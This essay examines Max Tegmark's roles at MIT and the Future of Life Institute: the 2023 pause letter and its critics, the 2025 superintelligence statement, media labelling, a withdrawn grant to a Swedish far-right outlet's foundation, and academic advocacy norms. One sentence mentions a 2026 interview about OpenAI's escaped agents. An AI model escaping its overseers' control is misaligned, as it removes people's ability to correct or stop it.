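Almost none of the participants had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Quite a few thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", though FLI lists him 44th among its most prominent supporters. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

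Struckman and Kupiec found that few signatories expected a pause to happen, but that many interviewees identified with the request for one. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, called a pause "a particularly wise decision". James Koppel, who has an MIT doctorate, went further than FLI and argued that nobody should develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there is even a 1% chance that they would wipe out humanity.

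Most signatories wanted to draw attention to the issue. Some hoped to give AI companies an excuse to be cautious, while others wanted regulators to act or the public to take the risks seriously. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, thought regulators, rather than a thousand signatures, would make a difference. The signatories all believed that AI development was moving too fast and that governments should not leave it entirely to the market.

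The MIT signatories were just as varied:

- Isola, who had spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, was most worried about countries turning AI into weapons. He said he would be more comfortable if development took place only in research settings.
- Kwon said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed.
- Rojas objected to chatbots that imitate people, such as products that present ChatGPT as a personal "coach".
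- Tenka was concerned about creative work. He said he felt "vaguely threatened" because he writes and does mathematics.

Tegmark campaigns mainly about the loss of human control to superintelligent machines, which is not quite the same as any of these concerns. If a signature is weak evidence that the signatory agreed with the text, the employer's name beside it is even weaker evidence of what colleagues at MIT believed.

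The study's sample is small, about three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and those with mixed feelings may have been the most eager to explain themselves. The students' main finding was awkward for FLI, but they were sympathetic to the letter and praised it for making a concrete proposal, which makes the finding more credible. The interviewees had also read and approved how the paper presented their views.

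Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards more powerful models. He said their executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". He seems to have expected much the same as the people he asked to sign.

### The objection from researchers whom FLI cited

FLI opened the letter by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and cited a dozen books and papers in support. One was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. The title refers to the idea that these models string words together from statistical patterns without understanding what the words mean. The paper's four listed authors included Emily M. Bender, a linguist, and two AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

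The authors rejected the letter in a response published on 31 March through DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, and pointed out that they had made similar ones in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

They made several arguments:

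- Talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and encourages people to trust them too much.
- It also shifts responsibility from the companies that build the systems to the systems themselves.
- Speculation about future catastrophe distracts from present harms, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, synthetic media and the concentration of power.
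- The people who suffer these harms should help to decide what happens, and not only technology executives or academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money.

They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to clearly label synthetic media. They were also dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed and by the favourable press coverage.

Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter promoted priorities and a narrative that benefit "the supporters of FLI". She also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Reuters described the Musk Foundation as a major donor to FLI, and PC Gamer called it the largest listed donor for 2021, when it gave about $4.2 million. Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gift that year was worth over a hundred times as much, so neither description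 gives a full picture of FLI's finances.

FLI addressed the complaint about present harms in its FAQs, published the same day as DAIR's response. It said it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation, damage to jobs and concentrated economic power. It also said that working on these problems did not rule out working on larger risks. As evidence, it listed policies it had supported, including the EU's AI Act and US action against misleading claims about AI.

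The critics overstated their case when they wrote that FLI had addressed none of the ongoing harms. The signatories had asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda" and had called for watermarks and liability. But they had not mentioned exploited workers. FLI's reply also didn't answer the objection that its most dramatic language was about machines replacing humanity, which could direct nearly all the public's attention to that risk even if FLI cared about ongoing harms too.

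The critics had a stronger case about the citation. Their paper was relevant to the claim that AI poses serious risks, but not to the claim that it has "human-competitive intelligence", which they denied. A citation doesn't ordinarily mean the cited authors endorse the whole document. FLI could have avoided the confusion by citing the paper for specific present-day harms.

AI has advanced enormously since 2023, so the critics' doubts about its abilities now look much weaker. Their argument about responsibility does not depend on those doubts, because a company is answerable for what its system does, however capable it is.

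The signatories and their critics also agreed more than the dispute suggested. Winfield told Struckman and Kupiec he was angry about the treatment of low-paid content moderators, and Vardi wanted to deal with the "clear and present danger" before any doomsday. Both signed FLI's letter, but they could have endorsed much of DAIR's response just as easily.

### From the 2015 letter to the 2025 statement

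The 2015 letter, on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, was much easier for academics to support. FLI asked researchers and funders for more research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society, without asking anyone to stop what they were doing. Signing mostly meant endorsing a research field, as scientists often do. Early signatories included academics from MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard.

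By 2025, FLI wanted a ban on developing superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the ban to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no fixed period, so the ban could last six months or forever.

The full demand is only 30 words long, whereas the 2023 letter filled well over a page. A short text gives people less to disagree with, which may have helped FLI attract signatories as different as the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

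People still interpreted the text differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the text does call for a prohibition, which could be lifted only with public support as well as good safety measures.

In FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) prominently lists two MIT professors besides Tegmark, Acemoglu and the physicist Frank Wilczek, who spoke at FLI's launch and later advised it. FLI introduced both as Nobel laureates and didn't mention MIT. Acemoglu had signed the 2023 letter as an MIT professor, before he won his Nobel Prize. The omission suggests that FLI doesn't use MIT's reputation at every opportunity, although it may simply have considered a Nobel Prize more impressive.

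| | 2015 | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | More research on robust and beneficial AI | A pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| Who would have to act | Researchers and funders | AI companies, or governments if companies refused | Governments, in practice |
| MIT signatories | Academics among the early names | Seven known professors, including Tegmark and Acemoglu, plus researchers and students | Acemoglu and Wilczek among the prominent names |

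FLI gathered signatures much faster for its 2025 statement than for its 2023 pause letter. FLI reported in a newsletter that almost 65,000 people had signed within weeks of the launch on 22 October, already twice the total for the 2023 letter. The count on its website is now 134,015. FLI dates the statement to 22 September, a month before the launch, and the pause letter to 22 March 2023, about a week before it became widely known. These may be the dates when FLI began asking people privately to sign.

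### "MIT Prof." in the headline

On 30 July 2026 the US news programme Democracy Now! published an interview with Tegmark about OpenAI's escaped agents. The programme called him an "MIT Prof." in the headline and an AI researcher and MIT physics professor in the written summary below it, but did not mention FLI in either. Viewers learned of the connection only when the presenter, Amy Goodman, introduced him. She named his two research centres at MIT and then added that he was a co-founder of FLI, "which advocates for the positive use of AI".

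All of this was accurate, but it left out a good deal. "Co-founder" refers to Tegmark's role in starting FLI in 2014, but he also chairs its board today. "Positive use of AI" is a mild description of the aims of an organisation that wants a ban on superintelligence and was paying for advertisements in favour of regulation. That campaign was directly relevant because the interview was about regulation.

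Goodman's description of Tegmark's research closely resembles the biography on FLI's website and names the same two centres in the same order. The programme's staff may have copied it, or FLI may have sent it to them. Either way, people introducing Tegmark had easy access to a text that listed MIT first. Guests don't usually write headlines, so the "MIT Prof." label is evidence of an editorial choice at Democracy Now!, not of how Tegmark asked to be described.

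Other organisations have combined his titles in different ways:

| Source | Date | Description of Tegmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fortune | March 2023 | "MIT physicist" who co-founded FLI |
| The Guardian, opening lines | September 2023 | "Scientist" behind the letter and FLI co-founder |
| Hardin, for FLI | October 2025 launch | FLI president and "a professor doing AI research at MIT" |
| Democracy Now!, headline | July 2026 | "MIT Prof." |
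| Democracy Now!, spoken introduction | July 2026 | MIT professor, FLI co-founder and author |

When Tegmark signed an appeal by the campaign group Encode, which has benefited from FLI's grants, Encode reversed the usual order of his titles and listed him as "President, Future of Life Institute; Professor, MIT". That order suits a political appeal better because it puts the role that involves campaigning first. The two MIT students also gave both titles, calling him a "physicist, MIT professor, and president of FLI".

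Journalists label other academics by their universities too. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), a report on a statement unrelated to FLI, calls Acemoglu "MIT's Daron Acemoglu" and describes John Cochrane, a critic of the statement, as "at Stanford's Hoover Institution". Such a label is a quick way to tell readers who someone is and why they might be worth hearing.

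For Acemoglu, that label covered the role most relevant to the story, but for Tegmark, a university label alone leaves out a second relevant role. In the interview, Tegmark said he was speaking from his "expertise as a scientist, an AI researcher" when he predicted that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it. He does research AI, and his MIT title is fair evidence of that. But viewers also had reason to know that he leads an organisation with a settled position on the question, just as they would want to know if a guest with the opposite view worked for OpenAI.

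FLI sometimes uses Tegmark's MIT and FLI titles together in a way that overstates the relevance of his expertise. In FLI's announcement of the 2025 statement, Hardin quoted Tegmark, with both titles, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". FLI's poll had found that 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The other 95% presumably included people who were unsure, and 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll shows strong support for FLI's view, but 64% is the better measure of that support, and Tegmark's physics professorship doesn't make the 95% figure more credible.

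A headline has room for only a few words, and most readers wouldn't know what "FLI chair" means. "MIT professor and AI campaigner" would be more informative and would fit in many headlines. Where it doesn't fit, the reporter can mention the second role in the article's first sentence.

### Whether MIT took a position

FLI designs its letters for individuals. It writes in *FLI Open Letters*, an index of its appeals, that "individuals need to make their voices heard" about new technologies. None of the 17 MIT entries from 2023 gives a post whose holder could speak for the university, such as president or provost, and MIT itself is not listed as a signatory.

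Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, came much closer to endorsing the pause. Bengio, its founder and scientific director, signed the letter, as did its president and chief executive, Valérie Pisano, and two other directors. Mila then publicised the letter on its website in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The headline presented signing as Bengio's decision rather than Mila's, but readers could reasonably conclude that the institute's leaders supported the pause.

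Organisations can also support FLI's initiatives. Trade unions, religious groups and political organisations endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI promoted in March 2026. MIT is not among the endorsers that FLI and news reports have highlighted, although FLI would have good reason to advertise an endorsement from MIT.

MIT's silence is not a sign of disapproval either. Universities rarely comment on petitions their staff sign, and taking a side would have meant choosing between colleagues. People at MIT could also be cautious about speaking for anyone else. In their student paper, Struckman and Kupiec listed MIT as their affiliation but warned that the contents did not necessarily reflect their instructor's views, or even their own.

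## The grant offered to a Swedish far-right outlet's foundation and withdrawn

In August 2022 FLI decided to give $100,000 to a foundation that the editors of a Swedish far-right website, Nya Dagbladet ("New Daily"), were setting up. It withdrew the offer that autumn and paid nothing. Max Tegmark had signed the letter promising the money as "Prof. Max Tegmark President, Future of Life Institute". When the story came out in January 2023, the headline mentioned an MIT professor.

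Expo, a Stockholm magazine and anti-racist organisation, first reported the story. It got the letter from Swedish authorities through a public records request and shared a copy with VICE World News, which then published its own article. The Future of Life Institute's fullest account is its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023).

### From the offer to the headline

The foundation held its first meeting on 1 August 2022 in Avesta, Sweden. Its board consisted of Nya Dagbladet's senior editors, and its stated purpose was to promote independent journalism in Sweden. Markus Andersson, the website's founder and editor-in-chief, became chairman. FLI says it told the applicants in August that it intended to give them a grant.

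The foundation had to register with the county's administrative board, where an official doubted that it had enough money to be viable. Its starting capital was about $9,500, a gift from the company behind the website, which Andersson also ran. In early September Andersson replied that an American foundation, "the big donor", had approved an application for $100,000. The foundation also gave the county FLI's letter.

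The letter appears to be dated 7 September, so FLI may have told the applicants informally in August and put the promise in writing later. FLI says the applicants asked for a letter. The timing suggests they wanted it for the county, but FLI has not said whether it knew how they would use it.

According to Expo, the county replied to the letter that it could not consider money the foundation had not yet received, and told the foundation to revise its formal purpose instead. The county registered the foundation on 20 October.

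FLI says it rejected the proposal in November and informed the foundation. Expo sent its first questions in mid-December and published its report on 13 January 2023. Tegmark posted a reply from FLI the next day, and FLI published its full statement on 18 January.

Neither Expo nor VICE claims that FLI paid any money. The November rejection is less well documented, because Andersson refused to discuss the matter with either outlet and FLI has not published the rejection message, which would confirm when it was sent. FLI has been consistent about the date, though, and its lawyers told Expo that the decision came before any press inquiry.

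### What Nya Dagbladet published

Andersson founded Nya Dagbladet in 2012. He had earlier held a leading position in the National Democrats, a now-defunct far-right party. According to Lingua Sinica's profile *Nya Dagbladet*, the outlet describes itself as humanist and ethnopluralist. Ethnopluralism is the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories.

Expo goes further and calls the outlet "pro-nazi". Its main evidence comes from the editors' own articles:

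- On International Holocaust Remembrance Day in January 2020, Andersson published an editorial questioning the established history of the Holocaust, including the figure of six million Jewish dead. He accused Jews of making false allegations of mass murder.
- Before Sweden's 2022 election, Per Nordin, another editor, urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group. He preferred it to a rival far-right party that he thought did too little against "the Jewish lobby".

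The website also published conspiracy theories about "population replacement" and covid-19, as well as claims that Muslims were trying to conquer Europe. In September 2022 it ran an article based on a fake report, supposedly from an American think tank, which the Russian embassy in Sweden then shared.

An editor's recommendation to vote for a neo-Nazi group is strong evidence for a label as serious as "pro-nazi". The site mixed this material with ordinary daily news, so a visitor who read only a few headlines could have formed a milder impression. Some people who looked at the front page after the story broke thought it seemed more like a populist site that leaned toward conspiracy theories.

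### FLI's seven steps

FLI says it received scores of grant applications in 2022. It listed the seven steps a successful application goes through and said the foundation's had stopped at the fifth.

| Step | What FLI does | What happened to this proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Receives the proposal | The foundation applied for money for a media project |
| 2 | Evaluates and vets it | FLI judged the associated newspaper to be right of centre and critical of the establishment |
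| 3 | Decides that it intends to make a grant | FLI decided in favour |
| 4 | Tells the applicant | FLI did so in August, by its own account, and supplied a letter of intent on request |
| 5 | Carries out further due diligence | FLI found that the newspaper endorsed ethnopluralism, and rejected the proposal in November |
| 6 | Sends a binding grant agreement for the applicant to sign | Not reached |
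| 7 | Pays the grant | Not reached |

Considering a media project was normal for FLI, which had already paid for popular science videos about superintelligence and nuclear war, and for *Slaughterbots*, a film about autonomous weapons. FLI said it was open to media organisations from across the political spectrum because it wanted to educate as many people as possible about these risks. It also said that Nya Dagbladet seemed to be one of the few Swedish newspapers to speak out against stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden.

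FLI described the project only as "directly related" to its goals. Andersson told the county that the money was for promoting independent journalism in Sweden, and in the passage Expo quoted he mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor AI. A series of articles about nuclear policy, for example, could fit both descriptions. But without seeing the proposal, outsiders can't judge whether it was a good idea from the wrong organization or a weak idea that FLI should have turned down regardless of who sent it.

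### A grant "approved" or only intended

A funder sends a letter of intent to tell an applicant that it plans to make a grant, before the two sides sign a contract. In its letter, FLI confirmed that it "has approved a grant in the amount of $100,000". It explained that it could give money only to nonprofits, and declared "our intent to transfer the grant amount promptly" once the foundation had registered, which was the only condition it set.

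In January FLI said the letter expressed its intent, based on its initial consideration, and "was not binding or intended to be binding". It said that a formal contract of several pages comes later and that funders often issue such letters when applicants ask for them.

The two descriptions are compatible on the legal point, since FLI could sincerely intend to pay in September and still be free to change its mind in November. They conflict over how much checking remained. Anyone who read the letter, including the county official, would have concluded that the foundation would receive the money once the registration was complete. According to FLI's later account, there was still another round of checks, which could end in rejection.

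The two accounts could both be true, though critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, argued that one had to be false. Someone who expects the remaining checks to be a formality can leave them out of a letter without meaning to deceive anyone. But the omission made the letter misleading, and a few words such as "subject to due diligence" would have fixed it. The people most likely to rely on such a letter are third parties who don't know the funder's procedures.

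The dates give FLI's account some support. The county registered the foundation on 20 October, which met the letter's only condition, yet FLI had still not paid when it rejected the proposal in November. We would expect this if another step remained, but FLI may also have been slow to pay, or nobody may have told it about the registration.

FLI could strengthen its case by publishing how many proposals it has rejected at the fifth step. If it regularly rejects applicants at that step after telling them to expect a grant, "approved" was a careless word for a provisional decision. If this was the only such rejection, the fifth step was probably more a formality than a real second assessment, and FLI came closer to paying than its seven-step list suggests.

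VICE initially reported, based on what Tegmark had told it, that FLI had "immediately revoked" a grant agreement after discovering the Swedish outlet's views. FLI objected the same day that it had never issued a grant agreement.

### Whether FLI should have noticed sooner

FLI accepts that its initial vetting was insufficient and gave two reasons. It said that Nya Dagbladet had played down its extremism, and that this was not evident from the website or the proposal. It also said that people now use labels such as "extremist" so freely that FLI had learned to question them. Tegmark gave VICE the same explanation and added that FLI's checks had confirmed that "sometimes these casual labels can be accurate".

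Some of the evidence against the outlet came too late for the first round of vetting. The article based on the fake report appeared in September, and Nordin's endorsement of the neo-Nazi group may also have appeared after FLI made its decision in August. But Andersson's Holocaust editorial was two and a half years old by then, and his history with the National Democrats also predated the decision, regardless of what the website showed about it.

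FLI's own example also weakens its first explanation. FLI said it was "blindsided" to discover that Nya Dagbladet endorsed ethnopluralism, a word the outlet used to describe itself. The outlet's statement using the word was evidently still public then, because Expo (2025) reported in a follow-up article that Nya Dagbladet had deleted it after several media outlets wrote about it. Looking up the word would have taken a few minutes, although it sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know it.

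The language barrier is a weaker excuse for FLI than for most American funders, because Tegmark grew up in Stockholm. Expo reported that he was one of three people on FLI's grants team. FLI has not said who vetted the proposal, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Swedish speaker read the website in the summer of 2022.

The follow-up contains one point in FLI's favour, that other professionals have also missed what the group behind Nya Dagbladet stands for. Andersson's company runs an English-language site, The Nordic Times, whose articles are mostly translations of Nya Dagbladet's, or the reverse. Expo found that international media had used it as a source more than 15 times. Grant Wyeth, an Australian journalist who cited it, said he had recognised its columnists as conservative but could not detect its connection to the Swedish far right. The comparison with FLI is limited, because The Nordic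 Times doesn't make that connection clear to readers, and quoting a news site requires less scrutiny than giving its owners $100,000.

### The denial to Expo and the lawyers' letter

When Expo asked Tegmark in December why FLI had decided to fund Nya Dagbladet, he asked where Expo had got "this incorrect information". He added, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." Expo then showed him the letter with his signature, and he stopped answering.

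If FLI had rejected the proposal in November, Tegmark was right that no approved grant existed by December. But his answer was at best incomplete, because the letter he had signed stated that FLI had approved a grant to a foundation in Sweden. FLI's January statement explained the silence that followed but not the answer itself. Tegmark's mother died on 15 December, the day FLI says Expo first made contact. FLI's treasurer was on maternity leave at the time and its secretary was travelling.

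Anthony Aguirre, then a member of FLI's board, wrote to Expo on 18 December that FLI "hasn't paid any money to the organization you mention and doesn't plan to". He suggested that personal circumstances had kept Tegmark from replying, and referred further questions to him. FLI later said it had given this answer on 15 December, three days before Expo's date for the email, so it may have sent two similar messages.

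On 23 December, the law firm Dentons wrote to Expo for FLI. The firm repeated that FLI had paid nothing and had no plans to. It added that FLI and its board had made the decision after detailed due diligence and before Expo's inquiries, and that "any implication to the contrary would be false". On 28 December, the firm told Expo that it would respond to the remaining questions "in due course". Expo had heard nothing more when it went to press over two weeks later.

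Nothing Expo quoted from the lawyers' letter mentions legal action, though some forum critics read its wording as a veiled threat to sue. Organisations often use lawyers when they expect bad publicity. Still, FLI could have avoided some of the damage by explaining the rejection to Expo in December, when it already knew its reasons. A short email that mentioned ethnopluralism would have conveyed most of what FLI published five weeks later.

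### The articles by Tegmark's brother

The only link Expo found between Tegmark and Nya Dagbladet was his brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, who had written for the outlet repeatedly over several years. Shapiro also runs a podcast, Folkets Radio ("People's Radio"), which Expo says promotes conspiracy theories. Nya Dagbladet presented the episodes on its website as "radio reports". Tegmark had been a guest on the podcast and had recommended it on Twitter, while noting that it included views neither brother necessarily shared.

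FLI denied nepotism, saying that Shapiro had written for Nya Dagbladet without pay, that the proposal requested no money for him and that his podcast carried no advertising. Tegmark also wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that his brother "never worked there" and that the outlet had "never paid him anything". FLI added that Shapiro had spent many years in Swedish public radio and television, that the revelations had shocked him and that he planned no further association with the newspaper.

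Nobody has produced evidence against any of this. FLI addressed whether Shapiro would have profited, but Expo had also asked whether he was involved in contacts between the outlet and FLI. Shapiro told Expo he had no comment on that question, and FLI didn't address it.

A conflict of interest need not involve money. A funder who knows that a close relative writes for an applicant may trust the applicant more than a stranger would, or may seem to. The usual remedy is to tell colleagues about the connection and leave the decision to them. Tegmark signed the letter, and FLI has not said whether he disclosed the connection beforehand or what part he played in the decision. The public documents don't show whether Shapiro influenced the grant.

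### The Swedish subsidy

In his first reply on the forum, Tegmark challenged Expo's description of the outlet. He argued that Sweden's former centre-left government apparently did not consider the foundation pro-Nazi, because it had "certified the Foundation as charitable" and had given Nya Dagbladet $30,000 in 2021. He added that FLI had granted them "zero dollars".

Nya Dagbladet did receive the subsidy, as Expo had reported. The Swedish press authority refused its application in 2020, and Nya Dagbladet responded with a series of articles that named and pictured officials, some of whom felt threatened. The outlet applied again the next year and received about $30,000 in various grants. Expo did not claim that the articles had caused the change.

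A Swedish media subsidy is poor evidence about an outlet's politics. Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i mediestödsförordningen (2018:2053)* (2021), the government's April 2021 amendment to the support rules, requires at least half of an outlet's content to be editorial and at least a fifth to be its own news coverage and scrutiny. The outlet also needs its own title, independent editorial resources and a legally responsible publisher. It must follow good media ethics, which gives officials some room for judgement, but none of these conditions concerns political views.

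The scheme supports papers across the political spectrum. According to tables from Mediemyndigheten, the Swedish media agency, the conservative daily Svenska Dagbladet received 40 million kronor in operating support in 2021, the communist weekly Proletären 3.1 million and the far-right weekly Nya Tider 5.5 million. Nya Dagbladet's $30,000 was worth roughly 300,000 kronor.

The registration is even weaker evidence. A county board asked about the foundation's finances and formal purpose, and registered it two days after the centre-left government left office. FLI did not repeat the subsidy argument in its full statement.

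### The forum's criticism and FLI's promised changes

Tegmark's first reply drew more criticism on the forum than the rejected grant might have drawn alone. He called Expo's headline "clickbait" and wrote that FLI "makes no apologies for engaging with many people across the immensely diverse political spectrum". He also condemned racism and bigotry in general terms. Critics said he had not explained why FLI had liked the proposal or what it later discovered, and that defending political breadth was inappropriate when the applicant's editors had questioned the Holocaust.

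On 16 January Tegmark added a paragraph in which he said that FLI finds Nazi, neo-Nazi and pro-Nazi groups "despicable" and would never knowingly support them. He also said he regretted that FLI had not understood the outlet sooner. The full statement two days later was more detailed and much less combative.

Some forum participants then thought people there owed FLI an apology, because they had begun demanding an explanation within hours of Expo's report and some had assumed the worst. One prominent early critic apologised for being too hasty. Other participants still thought the letter contradicted FLI's account. Both groups had a point, since the accusation that FLI had knowingly backed Nazis went well beyond the evidence, but FLI never directly answered the question about the word "approved".

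In its statement, FLI said it deeply regretted that it "may have inadvertently compromised the confidence of our community". It promised more internal review of grants and, where appropriate, external review. It also said it would ask for more information about an organisation, its staff and its history before moving a proposal forward, unless it already knew the organisation well or the applicant was "clearly unexceptionable (e.g. major universities)".

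This change addresses the main failure, because the serious checks now come before FLI tells an applicant to expect money. However, FLI promised nothing about the wording of its letters or about what its officers should do when a relative has ties to an applicant. The exemption for universities is reasonable, since a university such as MIT does not need to be vetted for extremism. But an application from MIT, Tegmark's own employer, could then skip the extra background checks, and FLI would have to rely on its conflict-of-interest policy.

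### MIT's place in the affair

Neither Expo nor VICE reported that MIT had supplied money or staff for the grant or had known about it, and neither quoted the university. FLI attributed the decisions to its own leadership, and its lawyers mentioned its board. On this evidence, MIT's only connection with the affair was that it employed the man who signed the letter.

Even the signature, as Expo quoted it, gave Tegmark's academic title without naming MIT. MIT's current rules allow more identification than that in outside work. Tegmark's authority to promise FLI's money came from his role as its president, not from his professorship.

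Tegmark's title had no visible effect, because the county declined to count any of the money, though the title could have made the promise more impressive to a Swedish official. His name may have mattered more, since he was named "Global Swede of the Year" in 2020 and became an international fellow of the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences in 2021. Expo did not report that Nya Dagbladet used the letter anywhere else.

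MIT was much more prominent in the coverage. In its headline, Expo called FLI an "Elon Musk-funded nonprofit run by MIT professor", which was accurate but linked Musk and MIT to a decision that neither is known to have made. Tegmark objected to the use of Musk's name, saying that Musk "plays no role in our grantmaking decisions". The same objection would apply to MIT, though Tegmark did not raise it. Expo made clear in the article that FLI was a private nonprofit.

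The university had not always kept its distance from Tegmark's work at FLI. Its news office, MIT News, shared Vox's profile of him and highlighted his part in founding FLI and his "work in reducing technological existential disasters". This fell well short of endorsing FLI's grants, but MIT did publicise a professor's outside work when the coverage was favourable. Journalists who mentioned the same connection in an unfavourable story were citing a link that MIT had publicised itself.

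## Where research ends and advocacy begins

Max Tegmark publishes research on whether people can control advanced AI, and he campaigns for laws because he fears they can't. Many professors combine research and politics. Critics worry that audiences can't tell the research from the advocacy, and scholars and universities have proposed several ways to separate them.

### Weber's lecture room

The German sociologist Max Weber made the classic case for separating scholarship from political advocacy in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich in 1917. He argued that politics has no place in the lecture room. His practical reason was that students need the course for their careers and have to sit in silence, so a professor who argues for a party there faces no opposition.

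His deeper reason was that science can't establish which values people should hold. A scholar can tell people how to reach a goal, what side effects to expect and whether their views are consistent, but they have to choose the goal themselves.

Weber's limits on political advocacy applied to professors only when they were teaching. Those who wanted to join political struggles could do so "in the press, in meetings, in associations", where others could answer them. He thought a speaker at a political meeting even had a duty to take a clear stand. So he would probably have accepted a professor who chairs a campaign group, as long as the campaign stayed out of the classroom. The public disputes about Tegmark concern letters, interviews and a grant, none of which involved a captive audience of students.

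Weber allowed scientific argument about policy when everyone already agrees on the goal. Nearly everybody wants humanity to survive, but campaigners for a pause in AI development can't rely on that agreement alone, because a pause could also delay new medicines or help a rival country catch up. Two people who agree about survival, and even about the size of the danger, could still disagree about how much risk is worth taking, a question that research can inform but not settle.

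### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, looks at what experts do to the range of choices rather than at where they speak. He sets out four roles in his book *The Honest Broker*:

- **Pure scientist:** does research and stays out of policy. Pielke doubts that anyone really manages this, because funders expect their money to be useful.
- **Science arbiter:** answers factual questions from decision-makers, usually as a member of an expert committee.
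- **Issue advocate:** tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option.
- **Honest broker:** clarifies or widens the choice, as a travel website does when it lists the available flights without recommending one.

FLI's call for a ban on superintelligence is what Pielke calls issue advocacy. Issue advocates "have a noble role in any democracy", Pielke (2007) wrote in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book. He objects instead to scientists who use their authority to push a policy while describing themselves as pure scientists or arbiters. In a later essay, he called this "stealth" advocacy the fastest way to politicise science. Weber similarly thought that pretending "to let the facts speak for themselves" was the most unfair way to press a political view on students.

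Pielke defines stealth advocates as people who *seek* to hide their advocacy, but outsiders can rarely know what someone intends. They can more easily check what the audience could have known. A speaker who openly demands a law and names the organisation campaigning for it is hiding little of their advocacy.

In Pielke's scheme, an expert's proper role also depends on the circumstances. An expert who sees a tornado coming should behave differently from one who advises on abortion law, because people facing a tornado want the same thing and have little time. Much of the argument about Tegmark's public role depends on which case AI resembles. If superintelligence is like a tornado, a responsible expert would warn the public loudly. If the danger is uncertain and people weigh it differently, the same behaviour looks like an attempt to end a debate early. Pielke's categories can't determine which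 case applies, because that depends on the facts about AI.

Other scholars doubt that anyone can sort scientists so neatly. *Controversy matters*, a 2017 study of how audiences judge scientists who advocate, describes an alternative from Simon Donner, a climate scientist, who places statements on a continuum by how much judgement they contain about what people *should* do. Classifying statements rather than people fits ordinary cases better, because one interview can include a measurement, a forecast and a demand.

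### The professor as a citizen

Weber and Pielke were advising scholars on how to behave, but a university also has to decide what it may punish. In the United States, the usual standard is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges agreed on. The statement covers research, teaching and what professors say in public as citizens, which academics call extramural speech.

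Under the 1940 statement, universities should not censor or discipline professors for such speech. In return, professors should be accurate, show restraint, respect other people's opinions and "make every effort to indicate that they are not speaking for the institution". The two associations also agreed that a university could bring charges if a professor's public remarks raised "grave doubts" about their fitness for the job.

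The conflict between the freedom and the duties became acute in 1963, over a professor whom the University of Illinois had dismissed for defending premarital sex in a student newspaper. The AAUP's investigators thought a rule requiring "appropriate restraint" was too vague to enforce. The following year the AAUP declared that a professor's opinions as a citizen rarely show unfitness, and are grounds for dismissal only if they clearly do.

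According to the legal scholar Matthew Finkin, the AAUP has never explained what would count as such unfitness, and the limit has quietly lapsed. His *Non-Disciplinary Professorial Speech* describes two cases that show how far the protection goes. William Shockley, a Stanford engineering professor with a Nobel Prize in physics, campaigned for eugenics in the 1970s with no training in genetics, and Stanford kept him. The University of Colorado did not try to punish Ward Churchill for calling victims of the September 11 attacks "little Eichmanns". It investigated complaints about his scholarship and dismissed him after a faculty committee found against him.

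Finkin also discusses an objection that the law professor William Van Alstyne raised in 1972. If universities protect political speech because professors are experts, they may start to judge that speech by professional standards, which could leave professors less free than other citizens. Finkin thinks events have made this worry less pressing, but professors still face a trade-off. They have wide freedom when they speak simply as citizens, but no special claim to be believed. If they say "I know this as a scientist," they are asking for more trust, and colleagues can fairly ask for evidence that meets scientific standards.

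The First Amendment restrains government, so it does not bind MIT, a private university. But on 21 December 2022 the faculty of MIT (2022) adopted a statement that protects extramural expression "without institutional censorship or discipline", with exceptions such as threats, harassment and plagiarism. The statement has no clause about fitness. The faculty also strengthened the draft by adding that even robust disagreements "shall not be liable to official censure or disciplinary action". Unlike the AAUP, they did not ask professors to make clear that they aren't speaking for the university. MIT's rules on outside work address this by forbidding other organisations to imply its endorsement.

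The working group that wrote the draft also says in its report (MIT, 2022) that academic freedom and general freedom of expression both protect professors who criticise public policy from within their own field. Its example is the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 by academics worried about nuclear weapons. Tegmark's statements on AI fall into this category now that he researches the subject, but in 2014, when he was mainly a cosmologist, they would have been closer to an ordinary citizen's speech.

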